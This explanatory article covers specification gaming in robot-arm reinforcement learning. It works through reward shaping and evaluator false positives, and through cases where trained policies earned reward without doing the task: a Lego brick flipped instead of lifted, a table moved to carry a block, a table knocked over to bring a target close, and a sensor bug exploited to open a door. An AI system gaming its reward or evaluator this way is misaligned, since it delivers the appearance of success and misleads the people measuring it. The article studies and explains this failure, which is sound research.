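# Shortcuts and evaluator-fooling behavior in robot manipulation learning

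## How a robot arm is trained by reward, and who measures success

Robot manipulation means moving objects with a robotic arm and hand, such as by grasping, stacking, or opening drawers. Engineers can program these motions directly, or compute them when they have a good model of how the arm and the objects move. Reinforcement learning is an alternative when they have no such model. The arm attempts the task many times, something scores each attempt, and a learning algorithm adjusts the arm's controller to make high-scoring attempts more common. Someone has to provide the score, but no one has to specify how to do the task.

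Since 2017, researchers have documented cases in which a robot arm earned the score without doing the task, which is usually called specification gaming or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The paper attributes this behavior to flaws in the specification, which includes the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward formula. The learning algorithm works as intended in these cases.

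### The training loop

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick as one part of a harder stacking task. The arm has six joints and a three-fingered gripper. Each attempt, or rollout, lasts 150 steps of 50 milliseconds (7.5 seconds). At every step the controller receives an observation, which is a list of numbers giving the angle and speed of each joint and finger, the position and orientation of the bricks, and their distance from the point where the fingertips would meet. It returns an action of nine numbers, one speed for each joint and finger. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers.

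After each step the simulator also returns a reward. For the pick-up task, the reward is 1 when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table and 0 otherwise. Popov and colleagues assumed the brick could be that high only if it was gripped.

Training starts from a policy with random settings, so the first rollouts are aimless. The algorithm adds noise to the actions, which keeps the rollouts varied, and stores every step: the observation, the action, the reward, the next observation. From this store a second network learns to estimate how much reward will follow a given action in a given situation. The algorithm then shifts the policy's numbers slightly toward actions with higher estimates, and the altered policy produces the next rollouts. Formally, the quantity that training tries to raise is

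$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t\right],$$

the expected sum of the rewards $r_t$ over a rollout, where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes early reward count for more than late reward. In the best of the settings that Popov and colleagues compared, the first policies able to grasp appeared after about 300,000 steps, or 2,000 rollouts. Their finished grasping policy succeeded from 99.2% of 1,000 random starting positions.

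The reward is the only part of the training loop that makes a lifted brick count for more than a brick on the table. The formula for $J$ contains nothing specific to bricks, and the same algorithm would run unchanged if the arm were rewarded for waving.

Training on a real arm follows the same loop, but with less complete information. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the state, the full condition of the robot and its surroundings, from the observations that sensors provide. A simulator holds the state in memory, while a real arm has joint readings and camera images. Choosing actions and computing the reward both require working out the block's position from these observations.

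### Sparse and shaped rewards

A reward given only for completing the task is sparse. Many robot tasks are most naturally rewarded this way, since a grasp, for example, either succeeds or fails. But the robot learns from differences in reward, so if every rollout scores 0, the stored data contain no evidence that any action is better than another. Ibarz and colleagues compare the problem to finding a needle in a haystack.

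*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy puzzle to show how quickly sparse rewards become hard to learn from. The learner must set a row of switches to match a random target pattern. Each move flips one switch and earns −1 until the pattern matches. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so random flipping almost never finds the right one. A standard learner could solve the puzzle only with 13 switches or fewer. Another standard learner, given sparse rewards, failed on all three of the paper's simulated arm tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up a box and moving it to a target.

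The usual remedy is a shaped reward, which also gives credit for intermediate steps. For the full stacking task, Popov and colleagues gave 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for stacking it, plus amounts that grew smoothly as the remaining distances shrank. When both bricks started on the table, the arm learned to stack with this full set of rewards but never with the sparse reward alone.

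A shaped reward also rewards things other than the task, so the best way to maximize it may not be the best way to do the task. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which the designers added points for hitting green blocks along the course. The trained boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks. One form of shaping avoids this problem by assigning every state a potential $\Phi$, a number for how promising the state is, and adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Any reward gained by moving to a state with higher potential is lost on the way back, so circling gains nothing and the best policy stays the same. Many hand-written shaped rewards do not have this form.

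Shaping can also fail. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several rewards based on the distance between object and target, but the arms learned none of the tasks. Some learned not to touch the box at all, probably because pushing it the wrong way reduced the reward and keeping still did not. Ibarz and colleagues describe a similar problem in door opening, where a bonus for staying near the handle discourages the arm from backing off to try a better angle.

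The hindsight paper's alternative, hindsight experience replay, keeps the reward sparse. If the arm pushes the box to the wrong spot, the algorithm stores the rollout a second time as though that spot had been the target, so the failed attempt also provides an example of success. With this change, the learner solved all three arm tasks almost perfectly. *RoboBallet* (2025), a study of several arms reaching for targets in a shared space, found that the method worked about as well as a well-tuned shaped reward. The method requires knowing which target a rollout reached. This information is available in a simulator, but a real arm needs additional sensing to get it.

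### Four kinds of evaluator

The evaluator is whatever assigns the score. The simplest is code that reads the simulator's state, which gives exact positions, orientations and contacts, without noise or a gripper blocking the view. This code misses anything its author left out of the formula. A test of the brick's height, for example, doesn't check whether the fingers are holding it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, judge such evaluators highly effective where the relevant quantities are available, but impractical in most real settings, where those quantities are noisy, incomplete or missing. Researchers can also train an arm with a different evaluator and use the simulator's state to count true successes separately, which is how many simulated studies detect a gap between the score and actual success.

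A real arm has to get its reward from its own sensors. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call this exceptionally difficult for all but the simplest tasks. The traditional method is a scripted check, a short program that decides from a few sensor readings whether the arm succeeded. For a pick-up task, it can test how far the fingers closed and compare camera images with and without the object. Other laboratories have added hardware. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, list motion sensors on door handles, tracking markers, scales under the objects, and a second robot arm that holds the object so that its position can be calculated from that arm's joints. These checks are easy to run and consistent, but each covers one task in one prepared workspace, and most don't work with rope,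 cloth or food. Each also measures a proxy for success. For example, a gap between the fingers shows that something stopped them from closing, which is usually the object but may not be.

People can often recognize a successful grasp more easily than they can define one, which is the main argument for using human raters instead of a formula. But a rater who watches a short clip from one camera sees only what that angle shows, and cannot touch the object or check a second viewpoint. Rating thousands of training rollouts by hand is also slow, so researchers commonly train a model on human judgments and use the model to score the rest.

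The fourth kind is the learned model. Some learned models are narrow, such as the classifier that Zhu and colleagues train to separate example images of the finished task from failures, whose output serves as the reward. Others are general vision-language models, which take images or video with a written instruction and return a score. A model that receives one image at a time cannot always tell what came before, and Zhang and colleagues point out that similar-looking states can mean different things depending on their history. For example, an open gripper above a block may be about to grasp it or may have just dropped it. Video resolves part of this ambiguity. Learned models are also limited by their training examples, because they can reliably reject only the kinds of failure that those examples included.

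*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of learned evaluators so far, running 27 of them on 1,117 videos of real robots. The strongest ranked whole attempts well enough for choosing or filtering data. None of the 27 signaled when the camera view needed to judge an attempt was missing.

### Why a rare false positive matters more in training

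A false positive is a failed attempt that the evaluator scores as a success. A few false positives barely matter in a one-off test, but they can determine the outcome of training.

Suppose an untrained arm makes 100 attempts to pick up a block. It lifts the block in 1 attempt, and in 2 others the gripper ends in an odd pose that the evaluator also scores as a lift. The remaining 97 are plain failures and score 0. The evaluator is wrong on 2 of the 100 attempts, so its accuracy is 98%. Suppose also that each round of training triples the weight of every rewarded behavior, leaves the other weights unchanged, and then rescales the total to 100%.

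| Rounds of training | Real lifts | Odd pose | Other failures | Success rate according to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 97% | 3% |
| 3 | 15% | 30% | 54% | 46% |
| 5 | 29% | 59% | 12% | 88% |
| 10 | 33% | 67% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

After five rounds of training, the evaluator is wrong on 59 attempts in 100, even though it has not changed. Its 98% accuracy applied to the untrained arm's attempts, and the trained arm makes different ones. More training does not help, since real lifts level off at one third.

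The tripling is an invention, but the form of the update is not. When an algorithm maximizes reward while paying a penalty for straying from its starting policy, the best policy reweights the starting policy's rollouts by the exponential of their reward. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, draw the general rule for robots: an outcome becomes more frequent when its average reward exceeds that of the rollouts it can replace. The ceiling has a formula too. If a fraction $p$ of attempts truly succeed and the evaluator accepts a fraction $\alpha$ of the failures, then the genuine share of the accepted attempts is

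$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 2/99$ this gives one third, as in the table. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* for language models, where the evaluator picks one of many sampled answers, but the arithmetic is the same whatever is being scored.

The opposite error, missing real successes, slows training, but the arm still learns to lift unless the evaluator misses every lift. If the evaluator accepts no failures but misses half of the real lifts at random, a lift earns ½ on average, and its weight grows by a factor of about 1.7 ($\sqrt{3}$) per round instead of 3. Real lifts reach 71% after ten rounds and 97% after fifteen.

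Lin and colleagues compared the effects of false positives and false negatives on a simulated arm that had to reach a point in space. They flipped a set share of the rewards at random, either from success to failure or the other way. The arm learned the task even with a very large share of false negatives, while performance fell sharply as false positives increased. If anything, this test understates the harm of false positives, because random flips favor no particular wrong pose, whereas an evaluator that errs on the same pose every time can train the arm to repeat it. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports a similar result in a video game, where false-positive rewards for following instructions did more harm than leaving those rewards out.

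Liang and colleagues conclude that an evaluator must be more accurate when its score is under more optimization pressure. Training a policy against the score for many rounds puts far more pressure on it than using it to sort finished recordings. Better algorithms add to the pressure, and Krakovna and colleagues expect a strong learner to find intricate shortcuts that a weak one would miss.

The calculation also shows why specification gaming does not imply intent. The odd pose becomes more common only because it was rewarded, through the same update that makes real lifts more common. The policy needs no representation of the evaluator, the designer's wishes, or the difference between the two. Words such as "cheat" and "fool" are common in this literature, but for robot arms they are best read as shorthand for the result.

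### Three sources of failure

A robot's score can stop matching its performance on the task at three points, which are best told apart by what a fix would have to change.

Sometimes the evaluator measures exactly what its author specified, but the rule allows something the author did not want. For example, an arm collected a lifting reward by flipping a brick over. Someone then has to rewrite the rule, because better sensors would not help.

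In other cases the rule is reasonable but relies on a false assumption about the physical setup, such as that an object stays where it was put or that the simulator's physics stays accurate under strange movements. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They observe that such assumptions are often details the designer never thought about. The designer can fix the simulator or the workspace, or stop relying on the assumption.

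The remaining possibility is that the rule is right and the world behaves as expected, but the evaluator lacks the evidence needed to tell success from failure. For example, human raters mistook a gripper positioned between the camera and the object for a grasp. Another camera or a touch sensor can supply the missing evidence, which rewording the question to the raters cannot do.

These categories overlap. The blocked camera also involves an assumption that the video would show the grasp, and a formula may be wrong because its author could not measure the right quantity and used a convenient one instead.

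## The Lego brick that was flipped instead of stacked

Popov and colleagues wanted a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. While they were still designing the reward, the arm at one point learned to flip the brick over on the table, because flipping it earned the reward meant for lifting. The flipped brick has since become a standard example of specification gaming. Popov and colleagues mentioned it in only one clause, in a list of three failures, and later accounts differ about exactly what earned the reward.

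### The stacking reward

The arm is a model of Kinova's Jaco, a commercial robot arm, in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Popov and colleagues matched it closely to the real Jaco in their laboratory because they wanted to know whether the same training would be feasible on hardware.

Within 150 steps the arm has to reach the brick, grip it, carry it and line it up with the other one. The shaped reward for this task, which Popov and colleagues call a composite reward, has these levels:

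| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers approaching the brick | rises smoothly from 0 to 0.125 |
| Fingers within a small box around the brick | 0.125 |
| Brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Brick at least 3 cm up and approaching its place on the other brick | rises smoothly from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

At every step, the arm receives only the highest entry that applies. The smooth parts use $1-\tanh^2(w\,d)$, where $d$ is the remaining distance and $w$ is a constant. This function equals 1 at distance zero and falls toward 0 as the distance grows. The code counts the bricks as stacked when a point near the middle of the first brick is close enough, in each of three directions, to where that point would be in a finished stack.

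Popov and colleagues also tried two versions between the sparse reward, from which the arm learned nothing, and this full set. When they added 0.25 for lifting to the stacking reward, the arm learned to lift, but very slowly. With another 0.125 for reaching, it learned to lift much sooner but did not progress beyond that. The finished policies stacked a brick already in the gripper in 98.2% of 1,000 random starts and completed the full task in 95.5%. Training for the full task took fewer than 10 million steps, or under 10 hours on 16 arms in parallel.

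### Three failures on the way

All three failures occurred while Popov and colleagues were designing this reward, and their accompanying video has examples of them.

In one case, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. The lifting reward depends only on height, so the arm earns the same 0.25 whether or not its grip covers the underside of the brick, where the other brick has to fit. Popov and colleagues do not describe the bad grips, but they note elsewhere that stacking depends on having picked up the brick sensibly, which none of the reward terms measured.

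In another, the arm lifted the brick and never put it down, because it would have stopped earning the grasping reward before it started earning the stacking reward. The geometry makes this plausible. A real Duplo brick is about 1.9 cm tall without its studs. If the simulated bricks were the same size, the middle of a correctly stacked brick would be about 2.9 cm above the table, and its underside would be lower still. Both are below the 3 cm needed for the grasping reward, so the arm would have to give up that reward to finish stacking.

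An invented example shows how strongly the reward can discourage lowering the brick. Suppose 60 steps remain, only lifting and stacking earn anything, and the arm needs 10 unrewarded steps to lower and align the brick. Holding the brick in the air earns 60 × 0.25 = 15. Lowering it earns 50 if the stack succeeds and 0 if it fails, so lowering is better only if it succeeds more than 30% of the time. An arm that has just learned to lift probably falls well short of that. The smooth terms raise the threshold, because a brick hovering next to its place earns almost 0.5 per step. Even if the arm still earns 0.125 per step for keeping its fingers near a brick it failed to stack, the break-even rate is about 51%. Since the final reward did produce stacking, its tolerance for what counts as a finished stack probably left far fewer unrewarded steps.

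Popov and colleagues attribute the last failure, the flip, to a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". Their rule assumed that a brick could be 3 cm up only when the arm was holding it. Whether that is true depends on where on the brick the code measures the height. A point on the underside starts at table level and rises when the brick turns over, even if the arm hasn't lifted it.

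Popov and colleagues give only the final reward formulas in their appendix, not the faulty one. They trained ten arms for each experimental condition, each from a different random network, but they do not report how many flipped the brick, how far into training this happened, or whether any of those arms later stacked it. They also do not describe the repair, which was presumably to measure the height at a different point. The case is good evidence that the behavior occurred and of what caused it, but it is no evidence of how common such behavior is.

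The appendix also seems to contain a similar small mistake. Popov and colleagues define the smooth term for carrying as a function of the distance between the first brick and its place on the second, but in the complete formula they use the position of the fingers instead of the second brick. Taken literally, this would reward the arm for keeping its fingers near the brick it already holds. The trained arms did stack, so the mistake is probably only in the written formula, but it shows how easy it is to use the wrong point when writing one.

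### Two retellings

The detail that the code measured the bottom of the brick comes from later writers. Irpan (2018) wrote in the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that the reward for the initial lift depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, and he described the arm as tipping the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in DeepMind's 2020 post that the arm was rewarded for the height of the bottom face when it was not touching the brick.

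The arm received a fixed bonus once the brick's bottom face was more than 3 cm up, although both descriptions suggest that the reward increased with the brick's height. A co-author of the DeepMind post later clarified this in answer to a reader's question, and it agrees with the published reward table, which gives a flat 0.25 for lifting.

If the reward had grown with height, flipping would have been a poor way to earn it, because turning a Duplo brick over raises its underside by only about 2 cm and an arm can lift a brick many times higher than that. The reader who asked about the post wondered why the arm did not place the brick upside down on the other one, which would have put the bottom face higher. A flat bonus would mostly explain this, since a flipped brick would earn exactly as much as a lifted one and flipping is easier.

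A real Duplo brick lying upside down on its studs has its underside about 2.4 cm above the table, short of the 3 cm threshold. The simulated bricks may have been larger, the faulty version may have used a lower threshold, or the brick may have ended up standing on one end. Popov and colleagues do not give the dimensions that would settle this.

The retellings also differ on how much of the task the faulty reward covered. In the DeepMind post, the height of the bottom face appears to be the reward for the whole task. Irpan ties it to the initial lift, and Popov and colleagues' own account supports him by placing the fault in the grasping reward. An arm that flipped the brick might therefore still have been able to earn much more by stacking it.

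### What the flip was worth

The published reward values give an illustrative estimate of how much more stacking earns than flipping, though the faulty version may have used different values. An arm that flips the brick at step 20 and leaves it there earns 0.25 for each of the remaining 130 steps, or 32.5 in total. An arm that completes the stack at step 50 earns 1 for each of the remaining 100 steps, or 100, plus a little for the lift. Discounting later rewards by 1% per step, a common choice, reduces the totals to about 15 and 38, so stacking still earns more.

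On these numbers, flipping the brick is a local optimum. Small changes to the behavior don't increase the reward, although a very different behavior would earn far more. Nudging the flipped brick back onto its base loses the bonus, and picking it up while it is upside down adds nothing. The arm also collects its own training data, so once it flips the brick in most rollouts, the algorithm has few proper lifts to learn from. Irpan similarly explains that a simulated running robot learned to move forward on its back because early success made it settle on that behavior before it had tried anything better.

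Whether the flip counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. Irpan takes the term to imply a clever solution that earns more reward than the intended one, which would exclude the flip because stacking earns about three times as much. The flip does qualify under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, because the arm satisfied the literal condition for a grasp without grasping anything. Their definition implies that the reward formula needs repair. But judging by the numbers, the steady reward for keeping the brick flipped was probably the other half of the problem, because it gave the arm a reason to stop there.

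Irpan lists two remedies. The designer can return to a sparse reward, which often leaves the arm with nothing to learn from, or keep adding terms and adjusting their sizes until the right behavior appears, which he calls "a very unfulfilling fight". Each added shaping term also gives the policy something else to exploit, a general problem described in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods for language models.

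### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. This method adds $F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move, and the designer can choose any potential $\Phi$. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

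The reason is visible when the added rewards are summed over a rollout that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_T$. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential of the final state is zero, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the rollout's starting state, so the arm cannot raise it.

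Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the result with a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. One move forward and one move back then earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point, so riding back and forth forever beats reaching the goal. If the added reward is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 at each place along the road, the move back also loses 3 points, and the loop loses 2. Klassen quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, whose simulated bicycle earned reward for heading toward the goal and received no penalty for heading away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point.

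Popov and colleagues' composite reward is what *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study that tested direct and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot, calls direct shaping. At every step the arm earns the value of its current situation, whereas potential-based shaping would reward only an improvement. If the 0.25 for lifting were a potential, with no discounting and a potential of zero at the end of the rollout, an arm that flips the brick would earn 0.25 at the moment of the flip, nothing for the next 130 steps, and −0.25 at the end. The flip would then be worth 0 instead of 32.5, and the stack would still be worth 100.

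The same change would also have fixed the arm that kept holding the brick. The arm would lose the 0.25 whether it lowered the brick or held it until the rollout ended, so trying to stack wouldn't lower its total reward. In the invented example, the success rate needed to make lowering the brick worthwhile drops from 30% to anything above zero.

Potential-based shaping would not have corrected the reference point, however. The moment of the flip would still earn 0.25, as a real lift does, so early training would still favor flipping. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on learning as leaving the rewards alone and adding $\Phi$ to the initial Q-values, the learner's estimates of future reward. A potential that counts a flipped brick as lifted is therefore equivalent to an initial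 belief that flipped bricks are valuable, which experience corrects only gradually. Wiewiora also warns that a poorly chosen potential can make learning very slow. His proof covers algorithms that keep a table of Q-values, whereas Popov and colleagues trained neural networks.

The theorem would not have helped much either. Ng and colleagues guarantee that the best policy stays the same, but by the published values the best policy was already to stack, and the arm had no way of finding it. Removing the steady reward would have made the flipped brick easier to leave, but would not have guided the arm toward the next step. Because the flipped brick already counted as lifted, picking it up would have brought no further reward. From there the arm would have had to discover stacking without guidance, at least until it came close to the other brick, where it would have had guidance only if the designer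 had added a potential for that. The bad grips would also have remained, since a potential based on height is the same for every grip.

Klassen's slides suggest choosing a better potential by estimating how much reward remains to be earned from each state. In one experiment they describe, a simulated agent has to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depends on how many flags it has collected and roughly how many steps remain. For a robot arm, reaching, grasping and stacking could serve as the flags. But this would still require a test of whether the arm had completed each stage, and the test for grasping was the one that went wrong.

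Shaping also doesn't fix errors in the reward for the finished task. Popov and colleagues' final test for a stack checks the position of a point near the middle of the upper brick, but not which way up the brick is. A brick held upside down in the right place might pass, depending on the tolerances, which they do not give. They report no such case. Krakovna and colleagues' fuller specification would rule it out by requiring the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. They add that it is easy to leave out one of these conditions.

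### Easier starting positions

Popov and colleagues also avoided the need for intermediate rewards by starting some rollouts close to the finished stack, where the arm can complete it by chance.

The simpler variant starts some attempts with both bricks on the table and others with the first brick already in the gripper. This improved the results with every shaped reward. Even when the reward covered only lifting and stacking, some arms now learned to do the whole task. The arm still learned nothing from the sparse reward alone.

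In the finer variant, a controller that can already stack bricks starts each rollout. It runs for a random number of steps, from one to the number a full stack usually needs, and the learning arm then takes over. The arm therefore starts some rollouts just before the bricks meet and others near the beginning of the task, so it can learn the last movement first. With these starting positions and only the sparse reward, every trained arm learned to stack reliably within 1 million steps. That is less than an hour on 16 simulated arms and about a tenth of the limit that Popov and colleagues give for training from scratch.

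Without a reward for lifting, the arm gains nothing by flipping the brick. However, this method requires a controller that can already do the task, or a person to demonstrate it. Popov and colleagues used a pre-trained controller, so their result does not show that an arm can learn stacking from a sparse reward without help. The test for a finished stack must also be correct, because it is the only remaining source of reward.

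### Reward code written by language models

Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to write reward code. The model receives a description of the task and the names of the simulator's variables, and returns a program that serves as the training reward. The program usually has the same parts as Popov and colleagues' reward, so it can fail in the same ways.

*Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a program of this kind for lifting a blue cube that stands beside a red one. It penalizes distance from the blue cube and any movement of the red one, and rewards finger contact and lifting. It counts the task as solved when the blue cube rises 5 cm. The cubes are apparently about 2.5 cm tall, so tipping the blue one over would not raise it far enough.

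The same work describes a successful stack in more detail. The cubes' centers must be within 5 mm of each other horizontally and about one cube's height apart vertically, the red cube must have moved less than 5 mm, and the gripper must stay in contact with the blue cube. This is a reasonable definition of a stack, but because the arm finishes with the cube still in its grip, the condition never tests whether the stack would stand by itself. Luo and colleagues' 2026 stacking experiments do test this. Their check limits position, height and tilt, and requires the cube to rest on the block without touching the gripper for the last three steps of the simulation.

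In *ROSETTA*, a 2025 system from Srivastava, Wang and colleagues at Stanford and Northwestern, people watched videos of a simulated arm and asked in their own words for changes, such as moving more slowly or putting a different cube on the bottom. GPT-4o interpreted each request and planned the stages of the task, and o1-mini wrote the reward code. Earlier systems such as Eureka assumed a fixed task with a known measure of success for testing each candidate reward. ROSETTA's problem is harder because the goal can change with every request, so there is no such measure, and the language model has to write the definition of success as well as the rewards leading up to it.

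The arms succeeded in 87% of attempts on average, across 116 requests. Because the generated code defined success, Srivastava and colleagues also asked the people who had made the requests whether they were satisfied, and robotics experts whether the code matched the request. People were more satisfied than before in 86% of cases. But when they chose among the trained policies, they picked the one with the highest success rate only 66% of the time.

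Some of the disagreement came from code that defined the wrong task. When a request used unusual phrasing, the language model often ignored most of it and returned the previous reward almost unchanged. The arm then scored well at a task no one had asked for. Partly for this reason, a version of the system that skipped working out what the person meant had higher success rates than the full system, but on requests that depended on earlier ones, the satisfaction score fell from 80% to 68%.

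Srivastava and colleagues also describe a case closer to the flipped brick. Someone asked the arm to push a ball along the table to a spot beside a bin, rather than pick it up and place it there. The generated reward encouraged the arm to keep its gripper closed, as a push requires, and gave a bonus for getting the ball to a point that was hard to reach by pushing. The bonus was larger than the penalty for opening the gripper, so the policies with high success rates picked the ball up and placed it. In the Lego case the reward for an intermediate step was too easy to earn, while here the reward for the end result was large enough to override the instruction about how to get there. The person who made the request instead chose a policy that gave the ball a weak push toward the bin and had a success rate of 0.

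## Arms that moved the table or the target instead of the object

In the Lego task, the code measured the wrong point on the brick. In two other simulated tasks it measured the right positions, but the designers assumed that the table would stay still. One arm had to push a block to a target and moved the table instead. Another had to reach a point above a table. The point moved with the table, so the arm reached it by knocking the table over.

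### The FetchPush task

FetchPush is one of the simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2018 in Gym, its library of test tasks for reinforcement learning. The robot is a model of the Fetch, a commercial robot with a seven-jointed arm and a two-fingered gripper. The Farama Foundation, which later took over maintaining Gym, documents the task in *Push*.

The gripper stays closed, so the arm can push the block but not pick it up. The policy moves the gripper a short distance 25 times a second, and a rollout lasts 50 steps, or two seconds. The block starts on the table at a random place within a 30 cm square centered under the gripper, at least 10 cm from the center. The target is a random point in the same square. The reward at each step is 0 if the block is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise, so the total for a rollout is between −50 and 0. Under these rules, the block starts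 within 5 cm of the target in about 7% of rollouts, and an arm that does nothing succeeds in those.

The policy receives 25 numbers describing the gripper and the block, plus the three coordinates of the target, but nothing describing the table. The reward also leaves out the table, since it depends only on the distance between the block's and the target's positions in the room.

### The table that carried the block

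In 2018 a Gym user named Chopra reported a similar case in issue 920 on the library's GitHub page. An arm trained with hindsight experience replay to slide a block to a target succeeded "by moving the table itself", according to the entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of several dozen such behaviors linked to the post by Krakovna and colleagues.

Andrychowicz and colleagues' method of relabeling failed rollouts probably made this shortcut easier to learn. Suppose an untrained arm bumps the table and the block moves 16 cm with it. Without relabeling, this rollout gets a reward only if the block happens to stop near the target. With relabeling, every bump that moves the block becomes an example of how to get a block to a chosen place. The method uses the block's position in the room, so it doesn't distinguish a block carried by the table from one pushed by the arm.

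The report concerns public code, so it is easier to check than most anecdotes. But the list entry is a single sentence that gives no success rate or number of training runs. It also doesn't explain how the closed gripper moved the table, such as by pushing against the edge or by pressing down and dragging. The entry is reasonable evidence that one trained arm moved the table, but it doesn't show how often others would.

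It is also unclear whether or when Gym's maintainers fixed the table. The version history in the task's documentation lists two bug fixes, both about how the simulation resets between rollouts. But that history begins with version 1 of the task, and Chopra's report was about version 0, so it would not show a fix made between the two. Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes* don't help either, because they have no entries between February 2018 and May 2019.

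### The table that brought the target

The other story comes from Irpan's 2018 essay, which lists odd behaviors that other researchers had described to him. A friend was training a simulated arm to reach toward a point above a table. The point "was defined with respect to the table", and the table wasn't anchored. The policy learned to hit the table hard enough to knock it over. The target moved with the table and happened to land next to the end of the arm.

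Irpan says that all the stories in his list are secondhand and that he had seen no videos of any of them, though none sounded implausible to him given his own experience. He doesn't name the friend, and there is no paper or code to check. The account is still a useful illustration because the behavior follows from the setup he describes.

A policy could learn to repeat a lucky fall that left the target beside the arm, because a simulator gives the same result each time the starting position and the forces are the same. If the table always started in the same place, a similar blow would make it fall in a similar way, and a lucky fall in one rollout would become a dependable source of reward. Starting the table in a different place each time would probably have made the shortcut harder to learn, though not impossible.

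### The two shortcuts in coordinates

Simple arithmetic shows why one wrong assumption led to opposite behaviors. Let positions be measured in centimeters along a straight line, and let $T$ be the distance the table has moved since the start.

In the pushing task, let $u$ be the block's position on the table, measured from a mark on the tabletop that starts at zero. The block's position in the room is then $T+u$. The target stays at a fixed point $g$ in the room, and the reward depends on

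$$d_{\text{push}} = |(T+u)-g|.$$

Suppose the block starts at $u=30$ and the target is at $g=50$, a distance of 20. The intended solution is to slide the block 16 cm along the table to $u=46$, which reduces the distance to 4 and earns the reward. Moving the table 16 cm while the block stays at $u=30$ on it also puts the block at 46 in the room, so the distance and the reward are the same.

The block has to move with the table without slipping, but this takes little friction. A table that moves 16 cm in one second, speeding up for the first half of that time and slowing down for the rest, accelerates at 0.64 m/s². A friction coefficient of about 0.07 is enough to hold the block in place, and wood on wood usually has several times that.

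In the reaching task, let $h$ be the position of the end of the arm. The target sits at a fixed place $c$ relative to the table, so its position in the room is $T+c$, and the distance is

$$d_{\text{reach}} = |h-(T+c)|.$$

With $h=0$ and $c=60$, the intended solution is to move the arm to 60. But if the table slides 60 cm toward the arm, $T=-60$ and the distance is zero even though the arm has not reached out.

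Irpan's table fell over instead of sliding, so how the target moved is less obvious. Irpan doesn't mention which way the table fell. As an invented example, suppose it tips toward the arm, pivoting on the legs closest to the arm, and that the target is attached to the table and starts 30 cm beyond the foot of those legs and 90 cm above the floor. After a quarter turn, the target is 90 cm on the arm's side of the pivot and 30 cm above the floor, about 134 cm from where it started.

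In one task the table carried the block to the target, and in the other it carried the target to the arm. Both designers treated $T$ as a constant, in which case the distances would depend only on $u$ and $h$, the quantities the arm was meant to change.

Swapping the two reference points would have removed both shortcuts. If the pushing target had been attached to the table, the distance would have been $|(T+u)-(T+c)| = |u-c|$, and moving the table with the block on it would not have changed it. If the reaching target had been fixed in the room, the distance would have been $|h-g|$, which does not depend on the table's position. Whether room or table coordinates are safer therefore depends on which objects the task is about. Pushing is about a block and the surface under it, while reaching for a point in space need not involve the table.

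### Wall Sensor Stack

A better-documented case involves a simulated character in a video-game-like world instead of a robot arm. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) trained a learner called R2D3 on eight tasks in which the character sees a 3D room from its own viewpoint and moves objects with an invisible hand. In most of these tasks, the only reward comes from collecting a large apple at the end.

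In the Wall Sensor Stack task, the apple is behind a door that stays open only while one of two blocks touches a sensor on the wall. The character can't hold the block there and also walk through the door, so the intended solution is to stack the blocks with one resting against the sensor. R2D3 instead learned to press a block against the sensor in a precise way that triggered a bug, which left the sensor active after contact had ended. The character could then walk through without stacking the blocks.

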